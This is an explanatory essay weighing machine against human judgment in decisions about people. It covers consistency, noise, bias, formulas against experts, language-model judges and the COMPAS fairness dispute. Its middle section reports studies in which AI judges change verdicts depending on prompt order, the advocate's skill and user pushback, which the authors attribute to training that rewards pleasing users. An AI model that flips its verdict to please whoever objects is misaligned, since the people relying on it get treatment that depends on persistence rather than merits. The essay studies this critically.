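# Trusting AI Over Human Judgment: Consistency, Bias, Accountability, Dignity and the Effect on Human Relationships

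## The argument for preferring machine judgment

Until recently, people made nearly all decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a loan, an intensive care bed, parole or asylum. Software now makes or recommends some of these decisions, and some psychologists and technologists think it should make many more. They argue that human judgment is erratic and prejudiced, and that a steadier and fairer system deserves more trust. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024), who are critical of this outlook, call it "AI optimism". Judgment here means reaching a decision by weighing considerations that no fixed rule fully settles, such as whether a candidate's strong references make up for weak grades.

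A decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person. The older kind is the statistical score, which multiplies each of a fixed list of facts about someone by a weight and adds up the results. The Toronto psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, gives an example that can be worked out by hand. An assessor marks each applicant to a graduate programme out of 10 on grades, research experience, writing, likability and so on, and might give grades a weight of 25% and likability 15%. An applicant with 8 for grades and 6 for likability gets 0.25 × 8 + 0.15 × 6 = 2.9 points from those two criteria, and the highest total wins. A person can pick the weights, as Inzlicht does, or a computer can use past cases to estimate which weights best predict a recorded outcome, such as whether borrowers repaid. Either way, the same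 inputs always produce the same score.

The newer kind is the language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers written prompts. A manager can paste in two whole personnel files and a list of criteria and ask which candidate is stronger, without first turning the candidates into numbers. The comparison can then include details that a statistical score may leave out, such as a reference letter or an odd career break. But nobody wrote down how much each factor counts, so people can't check it, and rewording the prompt may change the answer. Because of these differences, decades of research comparing people with statistical scores do not show how a language model would perform.

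### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A good decision about a person fits the facts of the case and treats like cases alike.
2. Human decisions vary for irrelevant reasons and lean against some groups.
3. Decision systems vary less and lean less.
4. We should defer to whoever errs less.
5. Nothing of comparable weight is lost by doing so.

The conclusion is that where a good enough system exists, it should decide.

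Researchers use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between decisions on the same case, and "bias" to mean error that leans in one direction, for everyone or for one group. A consistent decider gives the same decision on the same case each time, but that decision can still be wrong, since a rule that rejected everybody would be perfectly consistent. To defer is to let another's decision replace one's own, rather than to count it as one consideration. "Trust" may be too strong a word for what the argument supports, because we trust somebody who owes us something, whereas we can rely on an object such as a bridge.

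One can accept some of these premises and reject others. Experiments can show how inconsistent and biased human decisions are and whether machines do better, but not what makes a decision good or whose judgment people should defer to. Assessing the claim that nothing of comparable importance is lost requires measuring what changes and judging how much it matters.

The argument can also fail in two ways even if measurements show that machines err less. First, it relies on its opening premise that a good decision requires only accuracy and equal treatment. If a good decision also requires something else, such as an explanation or room for mercy, the decider with the lower error rate may still be the worse one. Second, an error rate is an average, so a system can make fewer mistakes overall and still go wrong in a kind of case that a person would recognise immediately. Whether to defer to the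 system then depends on how well people can tell those cases from the ones where they merely feel sure.

### A promotion

Suppose Ruth manages a team with one senior post to fill, and two of her colleagues, Owen and Farida, want it. Her firm offers her a system that will review both records and choose between them. Some managers already use AI for such decisions. WorkLife's *Most managers use AI for their top personnel decisions* reports a poll of 1,342 American managers by Resume Builder, a résumé service. Among those who used AI to manage staff, 77% used it for promotions, and about one in five often let it make final decisions with no human input. A résumé company's poll is weak evidence for the exact figures, but it would have to be badly wrong for the practice to be rare.

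By the argument's standard, Ruth decides well if she picks whoever the evidence shows will do the senior job better, and if swapping Owen's and Farida's records would have reversed her choice. This assumes somebody has already settled what "better" means, which depends on whether the post is mainly for a strong engineer or for a person who can calm a quarrelsome team. Settling that involves both qualitative judgment and a choice between goals, which Solove and Matsumi list among the difficulties for machine decisions about people.

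The premise about human failings implies that Ruth might choose Farida on Monday and Owen on Friday when only her mood and the file she opened first had changed. It also implies that she may unknowingly mark Farida down for being a woman. Such bias is hard to attribute to anyone, as an example from Google shows. Google's *Gather data* guide reports that the company's analysts found in 2010 that junior women among its software engineers were promoted at a lower rate than the men. Engineers there could nominate themselves, so such a gap might come from the people deciding or from differences in who sought promotion.

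Proponents of machine judgment contrast this with a system that would choose the same person on both days and give no weight to sex. Google came close to testing such a system. Prasad Setty, who set up the company's People Analytics team, says in a 2024 interview for *In First Person*, from the human-resources association SHRM, that his team built a formula for engineering promotions. Committees of senior engineers had been deciding these promotions in large meetings every six months. For 30% of the candidates' files, the formula could match the committee's decision with 90% accuracy. In an earlier talk, reported in Quartz's *Google came up with a formula for deciding who gets promoted*, Setty said the formula was stable over several promotion cycles.

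These numbers are respectable, but they measure how well the formula matched the committee's decisions. We can't tell from them whether the formula made fewer errors than the committee, because those decisions were the standard for correctness. The formula's stability supports the claim that mach
judgment is more consistent, but not the claim that it is less biased. If past committees had underrated women, a formula that matched them well would have underrated women too. Lucia Reisch, a behavioural economist at Cambridge Judge Business School who thinks that formulas tend to beat people, also warns that an algorithm that learns from biased data will probably reproduce the bias.

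Deferring to the system requires more of Ruth than consulting it. If it names Owen and her own impression favours Farida, she should promote Owen. Google's senior engineers refused to defer in this way. They hated the formula, and the company never used it to decide promotions. They kept the decision themselves but took the analysis as advice, because they wanted to know which factors mattered so that they could train new committee members.

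Their reason concerns the last premise, that nothing of comparable weight is lost. Setty summarized what they told him as "I don't want to hide behind a black box." They worried about what to say to an engineer who came to ask why the promotion had gone to someone else. Setty came to agree with them, partly because he thinks somebody has to take responsibility for such a decision. A defender of the argument can reply that this loss falls on the people deciding, and that Farida might prefer the right result to a sincere conversation about the wrong one.

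Existing research doesn't settle what Farida would prefer, so the last premise is neither established nor refuted. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, including a workplace promotion, and a strong majority in every country preferred a human decision-maker. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes such preferences as aversion to something that generally outperforms people, which makes them sound like a mistake, but they might equally be a sign that people value something besides accuracy. Findings on how people react to a verdict conflict. In three online experiments described by CUHK Business School, nearly 700 people imagined a decision on their promotion or performance review, and they reacted more negatively when AI made it. Chao and Choi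 (2026), however, report that people in their research were more likely to accept bad news from AI than from a human.

### Kahneman, Inzlicht and Amodei

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on human irrationality, put the argument bluntly. "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible," he told economists at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference in September 2017. The sentence appears in both the edited text of his remarks, Kahneman (2019), *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, and the rough transcript posted on Equitable Growth's *Must-Watch* page within days of the event. He added that where replacement is impossible, people should imitate an algorithm by following a fixed procedure.

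His reason was noise, by which he meant that people respond differently when they are shown the same thing twice. He relied on an old finding about clinicians. A clinician predicts some outcome for a large number of patients, and researchers then fit a simple equation to the clinician's predictions, not to the actual outcomes. The equation predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does.

An equation that only copies a clinician's habits can predict outcomes better than the clinician does, because it leaves out the noise in the clinician's judgments. Each judgment J is the sum of M, the part the equation captures, and e, the remainder. If e is unrelated to both M and the outcome, then J and M have the same covariance with the outcome, but J has a larger standard deviation. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so M must correlate better with the outcome.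 In a hypothetical case where noise makes up 36% of the variance in the judgments, the standard deviation of M is √0.64 = 0.8 times that of J. If the clinician's predictions correlate with the outcome at 0.40, the equation's predictions correlate at 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.50.

The algebra also shows that the finding depends on the remainder, e, being noise. If e includes things the clinician rightly noticed but the equation has no term for, dropping it discards knowledge. M also keeps any bias the clinician had, so a model of a prejudiced clinician applies the same prejudice more consistently. Kahneman's remarks therefore strongly support the claim that machines vary less than people, but offer hardly any support for the claim that they are less biased. That is roughly how he presented them, since he told his audience that people think of bias too readily when they try to explain error.

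In April 2018 Kahneman went further, towards full deference. In a public conversation in New York, reported by Relihan in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, he said that people and machines can work together "provided that machines have the last word". He allowed for emergencies, such as a bank employee noticing that the computer has approved a loan to somebody with a past arrest for fraud. But he thought such cases were rare, and he expected people with the power to override the machine to use it too often, relying on impressions that are themselves noisy and biased. His answer to the problem of cases that a person recognises on sight is therefore an empirical claim about how often people are right when they overrule the machine, which could differ between jobs.

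Inzlicht argues that predictive AI should be judged against the people who would otherwise decide. *Predictive AI is Terrible* is a reply to *AI Snake Oil*, a book in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attack the use of AI to predict what people will do. Inzlicht grants many of the failures they describe but says they prove little, because human deciders also fail, and usually more often. He adds that machine bias is easier to repair. His example is a health-care algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending as a stand-in for need. Researchers found the fault and largely removed it by reformulating the algorithm, and he doubts that anyone could do the same to a person. But they could repair the fault only because somebody had examined the algorithm, and Inzlicht himself asks for transparent rules and for tests of whether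 a system improves on current practice. His case for AI depends on such checks, so it gives Ruth no reason to accept a system that nobody has checked against her.

By 2026 he was applying this idea to his own work and to language models. In *I Just Evaluated 200 Applications and I Have No Idea If I Did It Right*, from January, he described ranking 30 students for a federal award and sifting 200 job applications without AI. He admitted that his evaluations vary with a file's place in the pile and whether he has a headache, and he was no longer sure that doing without AI had been the responsible choice. In *My Field Is Lousy With Shoddy Science. I Still Defend It*, from June, he recalled arguing that AI would do better at student grants and faculty shortlists because it follows a rubric, reads the whole file and will disregard a famous referee if the prompt tells it to. These are reasons to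 run a trial, but the research he had cited earlier concerned formulas with fixed weights, and a language model told to ignore prestige may not do so.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks whether AI could make legal decisions more impartial. He writes that law aims at impartiality but has to use phrases like "cruel and unusual punishment", which biased humans then interpret, and that attempts to make law mechanical have failed because ordinary code cannot handle messy cases. He thinks AI may be the first technology able to make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". If he is right, the law would face less of a trade-off between rigid rules and inconsistent judges. He suggests using AI to help judges, not replace them, and calls his ideas in this area vague. Anthropic sells language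 models, which is a reason to want independent evidence for his view.

Dominguez Braswell, writing as a judge in *More than data*, replied to him that impartiality alone does not guarantee justice. She cites *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which Thurgood Marshall won a US Supreme Court ruling against racially segregated schools by challenging decades of precedent. A court that simply treated the new case like the old ones would have decided it wrongly. She disputes the premise about what a good decision is, not the comparison of error rates.

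### The effect on people's dealings with one another

Even if all five premises are true of Ruth's decision, letting the system decide could change the relationships among her, Owen and Farida in ways that error rates don't measure. When the choice was Ruth's, she had to know their work well enough to make it, and they had reason to show it to her, argue with her and hold her to what she had said. Some of that may be lost if the system decides. But if Chao and Choi are right about bad news, the person refused might be less likely to hold a grudge against Ruth if the refusal came from software.

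Defenders of the argument disagree about AI companionship. In the same 2017 remarks, Kahneman imagined that many old people would prefer a friendly, always pleasant robot to care from their own children, and he did not present this as a loss. Inzlicht is more worried. In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue that loneliness prompts people to seek each other out, much as hunger prompts them to eat, and that an AI companion can relieve the loneliness without providing human connection. Friends disagree with us, disappoint us and tell us when we are wrong, whereas these companions agree with nearly everything. The three still think it would be cruel to withhold such a companion from an isolated widow of 85, and they worry more about an adolescent who has yet to learn how to make friends. Inzlicht can hold this view and still want AI to draw up the faculty shortlist,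 because the list can be accurate even if colleagues no longer discuss it with each other.

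## Consistency: what it is worth and whether machines have it

Kahneman's case for algorithms rested on noise, the subject of a book he later wrote with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the strategy professor Olivier Sibony. *Noise* (2021) divides unwanted variation into three kinds, which Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University, explains in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Among judges in a courthouse, level noise is the difference in their average severity. Pattern noise is the difference in how they react to particular kinds of case, as when a usually lenient judge is very harsh with repeat offenders. Occasion noise is the variation within one judge, whose sentence for the same crime may depend on mood or the weather. Strictly, the book counts occasion noise as the unstable part of pattern noise.

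*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) gives an invented table in which three judges sentence identical cases at three different times. Judge Y gives five years every time, Judge X gives three, four and two years, and Judge Z gives four, six and two. The two-year gap between X's average and Y's is level noise, and the variation in Z's sentences is occasion noise. The table can't show pattern noise, which appears only when judges sentence different kinds of case.

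If one formula with fixed weights replaced all three judges, level noise would disappear because there would be only one decider, and occasion noise would disappear too. The formula would still have its own pattern. If it were oddly severe on repeat offenders, it would be so in every such case, and a search for noise would never reveal this because there would be no differing decisions to compare.

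### How far apart people are

To measure noise, researchers give many professionals the same case and see how far apart their answers are. Wladawsky-Berger (2021) describes a 2015 audit in which 48 underwriters at a large insurance company read realistic case summaries and set a premium for each, as they did at work. Kahneman, who was involved, explained the measure in remarks that Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) reprints. The researchers divide the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums for the same case by the average of the two. If one sets $8,000 and the other $14,000, the $6,000 difference is 55% of the $11,000 average.

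That is the median difference the audit found, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?*. Among claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43%. For the book, 828 senior executives were asked how much variation they would expect between experts, and their median answer was 10%. Kahneman told his audience that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time". The figures don't show that, since premiums this scattered could still be higher on average for riskier customers. But what a given customer paid depended heavily on which underwriter handled the file.

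*Noise* takes its evidence on sentencing from the study by Clancy and colleagues. In 1979 interviewers visited American federal judges in their chambers and asked them to sentence 16 imaginary offenders, each described by seven facts such as age, criminal record and the sum stolen. *Noise* puts the number of judges at 208, in a passage that Simple Justice's *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021) quotes, but the original article gives a sample of 264. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years, as Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* reports. Clancy and colleagues warned against treating their figures as exact measures of disparity in real courts. Judges might agree more if they knew more than seven facts. But the study measured only disagreement between judges, not how much the same judge's sentences would vary from one occasion to another, so it probably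 understated the total variation.

Andrzej Uhl, a criminologist at Cambridge, also objects that busy judges in studies of this kind have no reason to think hard about an imaginary thief. He and Justin Pickett therefore used Poland's judicial examination, a six-hour test in which several hundred candidates sentence the same offender from a detailed file, with their careers at stake. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology's summary of their December 2025 publication, 54% of candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% actual prison and 5% a fine. Two candidates picked at random would have disagreed about the type of punishment roughly 61% of the time. People sitting an exam may vary more than judges who have worked together for years, and Katz and Zamir found low noise. Still, the Polish result removes the suspicion that judges in the older studies disagreed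 only because they weren't paying attention.

### Bias squared plus noise squared

Statisticians usually score an error by squaring it, so that a large miss counts for much more than a small one, and then averaging over many decisions. The result, called mean squared error, splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose judges' sentences for the same case are two months too harsh on average, with a standard deviation of 12 months, while a machine's are six months too harsh on average, with a standard deviation of one month.

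| | Bias (months) | Noise (months) | One decision | Average of ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 2 | 12 | 4 + 144 = 148 | 4 + 14.4 = 18.4 |
| Machine | 6 | 1 | 36 + 1 = 37 | 36 + 0.1 = 36.1 |

On a single decision the machine does far better, although its bias is three times as large. This is why Kahneman thought people underrate consistency. But if ten judges sentence the same defendant independently and the court averages their sentences, their individual errors partly cancel. The noise term falls to a tenth, while the bias stays at two months. Running the machine ten times barely helps, because nearly all of its error is bias, which is the same in every run. Five judges are enough to beat the machine, with an error score of 32.8 against 36.2.

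Courts can rarely assign five judges to one burglary case, and a defendant whose judge was too harsh is not helped by another judge's leniency towards someone else. Dhar gives the example of two felons who should both get five years but instead get three and seven. Both sentences are wrong even though their average is right. When one person decides alone, noise is therefore an injustice, and there is a strong case for using a consistent machine. But an institution that can easily collect several independent opinions on the same person can remove much of the noise without a machine. Ruth could do this by asking three other managers to read Owen's and Farida's files separately.

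The equation also treats a month too long in prison as exactly as bad as a month too short, which many people would reject. More seriously, nobody can calculate the bias of a sentence without knowing what the right sentence was. An audit can measure how much judges differ without knowing this, so there are decent figures for noise in sentencing, but nobody has numbers like the 2 and the 6 in the example.

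### Formulas against experts

Researchers who study prediction avoid this problem by choosing outcomes that can be checked later, such as whether a patient relapses or a student graduates. The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of work in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He collected some twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules had predicted the same outcomes, and the clinicians were almost never more accurate.

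Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that formulas tended to beat experts even when every fact was given the same weight, rather than the best weight a computer could find. Dawes first put the facts on a common scale. Even random weights did well, provided each fact counted in the right direction. People are therefore useful for deciding which facts matter and in which direction, but much less useful for adding them up. Inzlicht's hand-weighted admissions score relies on the same division of labour.

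In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a review of 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared formulas with expert judgment. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how the reviewers counted, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close. The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the people concerned, which counts against the view that human judgment is valuable because it involves meeting the candidate. But a 10% advantage with many near-ties is much smaller than Kahneman's advice would suggest. Where the two are equally accurate, the case for the formula has to rest on cost or on treating people alike.

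Formulas may also outperform judges for reasons other than consistency. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) discusses an algorithm by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that predicts which defendants are safe to release on bail. The strictest judges were strict with everyone, not especially with the riskiest defendants. If they had chosen the riskiest defendants to jail, they could have jailed the same number of people with a 75.8% larger reduction in crime, or achieved the same reduction by jailing only 48.2% as many. These are estimates, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done on bail. The post attributes the algorithm's success to less bias and no noise. The bias it identifies is the judges' tendency to misjudge high-risk defendants by focusing on the current charge, a mistake that greater consistency alone would not have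 corrected.

Sunstein (2022) writes in *Governing by Algorithm?* that "algorithms eliminate noise." This is true of a formula with fixed weights, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A language model is also an algorithm, but an institution that uses one can get a different verdict by running it again, rearranging the prompt, giving it a better-written argument or switching to a different model, all of which researchers have now tested.

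### Asking the same model twice

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two answers to a question was better, and repeated this 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 86% of a model's verdicts matched its own majority verdict. The models strayed from their majority 2.9% of the time on 14 of the questions and 23.6% of the time on the other 15. This was a hard test because the answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the inconsistency may come from order rather than chance.

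Yagubyan compares the 86% with a study in which human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, but the figures aren't comparable. The 86% is agreement with a majority. If a question splits 86 to 14, two runs picked at random will agree only 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time. The 81% is agreement between different people, not between one person's first and second opinions.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three freely downloadable models three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured agreement between runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.8. The models scored 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 when judging whether a summary was faithful to an article, and between 0.27 and 0.56 when picking the better of two chatbot conversations. On the second task, the most consistent model, Qwen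 3, gave the same verdict all three times in just 61% of cases. The human ratings in these datasets include no repeats, so we can't tell whether a person would have been more consistent.

Larger and newer models are more consistent. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 set-ups, each a particular model with a given level of step-by-step reasoning, on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had split the judges. Given only the facts and the legal question, the set-ups built on large Claude, Gemini and GPT models returned their usual verdict in 89% to 97% of runs. For the two least consistent set-ups, both small models, the figure was about 71%. A rate of 97% is impressive on cases that divided experts, and by this test it seems plausible that the best models vary less than people.

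An institution can also turn the randomness down. When Yagubyan did so, GPT-4o-mini departed from its majority verdict only 2.8% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 7.9%. But a more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had models label summaries, Qwen 3 scored 79.4% against human labels with a single ordinary run, 79.2% with the randomness off, and 80.6% with the majority of three ordinary runs. The three methods ranked in the same order for the other two models. The error equation explains this, because taking a majority cancels some of the noise, while switching off the randomness fixes the model on one answer, which may be wrong.

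### Order, wording and advocacy

If Ruth pasted Owen's file into the prompt above Farida's, it might help him. Suttle and Lillis gave their models the arguments of both parties to each appeal, then repeated the trials with the order reversed. The winner changed in 11% of trials for the most stable set-ups and 58% for the least stable. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, but in almost every case reversing the order changed the winner much more often than repetition alone did. Eight of the 20 set-ups consistently favoured one position, three the party presented first and five the party presented second. In the other 12, order affected the result in no predictable direction, which is harder to correct for.

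The wording of a prompt can also change the verdict. Yagubyan wrote two prompts that meant the same thing, one telling the model it was an impartial judge and the other asking it to act as a fair evaluator and work step by step. The majority verdict differed between them in 5 of 20 comparisons. The test was small, and some of the five differences may have been due to chance in near-ties.

Ruth's firm could use the same wording every time and run each comparison in both orders. If the two runs disagreed, she would at least learn that the case was close. Standardizing the wording alone would make the system more consistent but no less arbitrary, because one person's chance choice of words would then decide every close case the same way for years.

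The advocate's skill raises a more awkward problem, because a good judge should respond to arguments. Suttle and Lillis had four language models of differing ability write 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of each appeal, and assigned them at random. If a judge ignored who argued better, each advocate would win half the time. Persuadability is how far an advocate's win rate is from half. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other 25, persuadability is (75 − 25) / (2 × 100) = 0.25. All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some extent. Stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the model judging, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials.

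Perhaps the stronger advocates raised better points, and the judge was right to be persuaded. To check, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against a copy of itself, after showing one copy the arguments that the real lawyers used. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. So substance matters, but a good part of the stronger advocates' advantage may still come from presentation. A promotion system with this weakness would favour Farida over Owen if she had a better writing assistant.

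A low persuadability score can also mislead. GPT-5-nano, with its reasoning set to the minimum, had the lowest score of any set-up, but it was probably failing to tell good arguments from bad ones rather than judging independently. This was the set-up whose verdict changed in 58% of trials when the order changed. It also switched sides in 82% of trials when it read only an argument against its first verdict, while the large Gemini and GPT models switched in fewer than 20% of such trials.

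With more reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of trials when it simply read the opposing argument, but in 55% when the same argument came as a reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to training that rewards models for pleasing the user. This should worry anyone designing an appeals process, because people who kept complaining would get better results than people with equally good cases who accepted the first answer. Human judges also respond to skilled lawyers and persistent litigants. The study did not put human judges through the same trials, so it shows that these models treat like cases differently, but not that they do so more than people.

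### Choosing the model

A firm that replaces human deciders with a language model still has to choose which model to use. The two models in Yagubyan's study came from the same company but preferred the same answer on only 22 of 29 questions, or 76%. If different courts or employers chose different models, people's treatment would again depend on where their file went, which is level and pattern noise. Treatment can also change within one institution over time. Partway through Suttle and Lillis's study, Google withdrew the version of Gemini they were testing, and they had to rerun trials on its successor. A similar withdrawal could leave an employer unable to keep a promise to treat this year's candidates the same as last year's.

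Models from different companies can also resemble one another more than they resemble people. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 analyse free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek then graded how thorough its reasoning was compared with the court's. On the same type of scale that Haldar and Hockenmaier used, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. Each model's grades correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

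The gap is smaller than it looks. The students gave high marks to nearly everything, which lowers this kind of score, and their marks were within one point of each other 87% of the time. When grading conciseness, the models agreed with each other no better than the students did. The study is also small, with 22 cases. But Raina and colleagues have good reason to warn that reliable graders may not be valid ones, because three models may agree only because they share a habit.

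The same experiment contains an example of consistency without judgment. GPT-5.4 predicted the court's ruling correctly in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt. The court found a violation in 77% of them, so a program that always answered "violation" without reading the cases would have been about as accurate and perfectly consistent.

### When everyone uses the same system

When several decision-makers make the same errors, they do more damage than their error rate suggests. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a good applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they all use one system that wrongly rejects 30%, all ten reject the same 30% of good applicants. Good applicants average three wrongful rejections out of ten in both cases, but the shared system concentrates those rejections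 on the same people.

Human employers' mistakes aren't independent, because prejudices and hiring fashions spread. Imagine that one good applicant in ten has something that puts every employer off, such as a long career break, and faces a 90% chance of rejection each time, while the others face about 23%. The overall rejection rate is still 30%, but now about 3.5% of good applicants are rejected by all ten employers. That is thousands of times worse than 6 in a million, but still far better than the 30% who would be shut out by a common system with the same error rate. Greater accuracy doesn't remove the problem. A common system that wrongly rejected only 10% would be more accurate than any of the ten employers, but would still shut those 10% out of every job.

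The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal theorist Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary decisions by algorithms become a serious moral wrong when the same silly reason shuts someone out of a whole range of opportunities. In their view, one employer who turns somebody down for such a reason does not usually wrong that person, who can apply elsewhere. This challenges the premise that we should defer to whoever errs less. Each employer may be right to prefer the more accurate system, but applicants may still be worse off when every employer does so.

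Employers can also lose when they share an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan model two firms that hire in turn from the same pool. If the second firm uses the same ranking as the first, it takes the next name on the list, and any mistakes in the ranking remain. If it makes its own assessment, it may spot a candidate the ranking placed too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even when it is more accurate than either firm's own judgment, and that each firm can still have an incentive to adopt it.

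Defenders of decision systems answer that people can deliberately make the systems differ. Employers could use systems from different makers, trained on different data, or add some randomness to the decision, as Creel and Hellman themselves propose. If ten employers each gave a borderline applicant an independent 50% chance, only about one such applicant in a thousand would be rejected by all ten. This would reduce accuracy only slightly, because a system's ranking of people near the cut-off is mostly guesswork.

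This works for borderline cases but does not help a good applicant whom the system confidently places at the bottom, since no sensible lottery would give her much of a chance. Helping her requires systems that make different mistakes, and the evidence on whether language models do so is mixed. Yagubyan's two models disagreed on a quarter of questions, while the graders in the human-rights study had more in common with each other than with the students. The remedy also suits hiring much better than criminal sentencing. An applicant can try ten employers and needs only one to say yes, so variety among them protects her. A defendant gets one sentence from one court, and adding chance to it would bring back the randomness that Kahneman wanted machines to end.

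## Bias: less of which kind, and compared with whom

A consistent system that is biased against a group is biased in every case, so proponents of machine judgment must also argue that decision systems are less biased than people. "Less biased" can mean at least four things, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

| Meaning | What it requires | What one must know to check it |
|---|---|---|
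| Smaller average error | Counting everyone together, decisions lean less in one direction, such as towards harshness | The right answer in each case |
| No effect of group membership | Changing only a person's sex, race or age leaves the decision unchanged | Only the decisions |
| Equal error rates | Mistakes of each type fall equally often on every group | How everybody would have turned out, including those refused |
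| Scores with the same meaning | People with the same score turn out equally well on average, whatever their group | How people at each score turned out |

Average error in this sense is the bias term in the error equation. The other three meanings compare groups. If Ruth's firm puts a man's name on Farida's file and the system's decision stays the same, then her sex, or at least her name, has no effect on that decision. But if the system strongly favors unbroken service, and more women than men at the firm have taken career breaks, it could still pass over capable women more often than capable men, and its error rates would be unequal.

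Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also discusses statistical parity, which means selecting the same share of each group. She thinks this can suit hiring and university admissions but is hard to justify when predicting crime.

### The COMPAS dispute

A system usually can't have equal error rates across groups and also give scores that mean the same thing for each group. Researchers proved this during an argument about COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica examined the score's record in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants had received high-risk scores nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants had received low-risk scores about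 half as often as white defendants.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both races, because about the same share of black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend. Other critics of ProPublica found that each score on the scale went with a similar rate of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right about the figures, because four quantities are tied together:

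- The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the label misses.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders who wrongly get the label.

Her identity connects them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

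One can check this by counting. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 500 reoffend and 500 do not. If the label has a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3, 350 of the reoffenders have it. If its positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.7, those 350 are 70% of everyone with the label, so 500 people have it, and 150 of them do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 150 out of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 30%.

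In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.3 and the same PPV and FNR, 210 of the 300 reoffenders get the label. They make up 70% of the 300 people labeled, so the other 90 are labeled wrongly. Those 90 are about 13% of the 700 non-reoffenders.

The high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders in each, yet a harmless person in the group with the higher base rate is more than twice as likely to get it. Suppose the system also wrongly labelled 30% of harmless people in the other group, while still catching 70% of reoffenders. That group would then have 210 wrong labels and 210 right ones, so a high-risk label would be correct half the time there, against 70% of the time in the group with more reoffenders. A formula that makes fewer mistakes can shrink the gap, but only equal base rates or a label that is never given to a harmless person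 would remove it.

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If, in both groups, 70% of the people labelled high risk reoffended and 30% of reoffenders were labelled low risk, these base rates alone would produce false positive rates of 31% for black defendants and 19% for white defendants. The real gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones. Some critics said that ProPublica had set the cut-off for high risk too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at the higher cut-off they preferred.

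The identity also applies to human judges. If a judge's suspicions were equally reliable for black and white defendants, her error rates would also differ between the two groups. ProPublica's finding therefore shows that COMPAS put a heavier burden on black defendants who did not reoffend. It does not show that judges working without COMPAS would have burdened them less.

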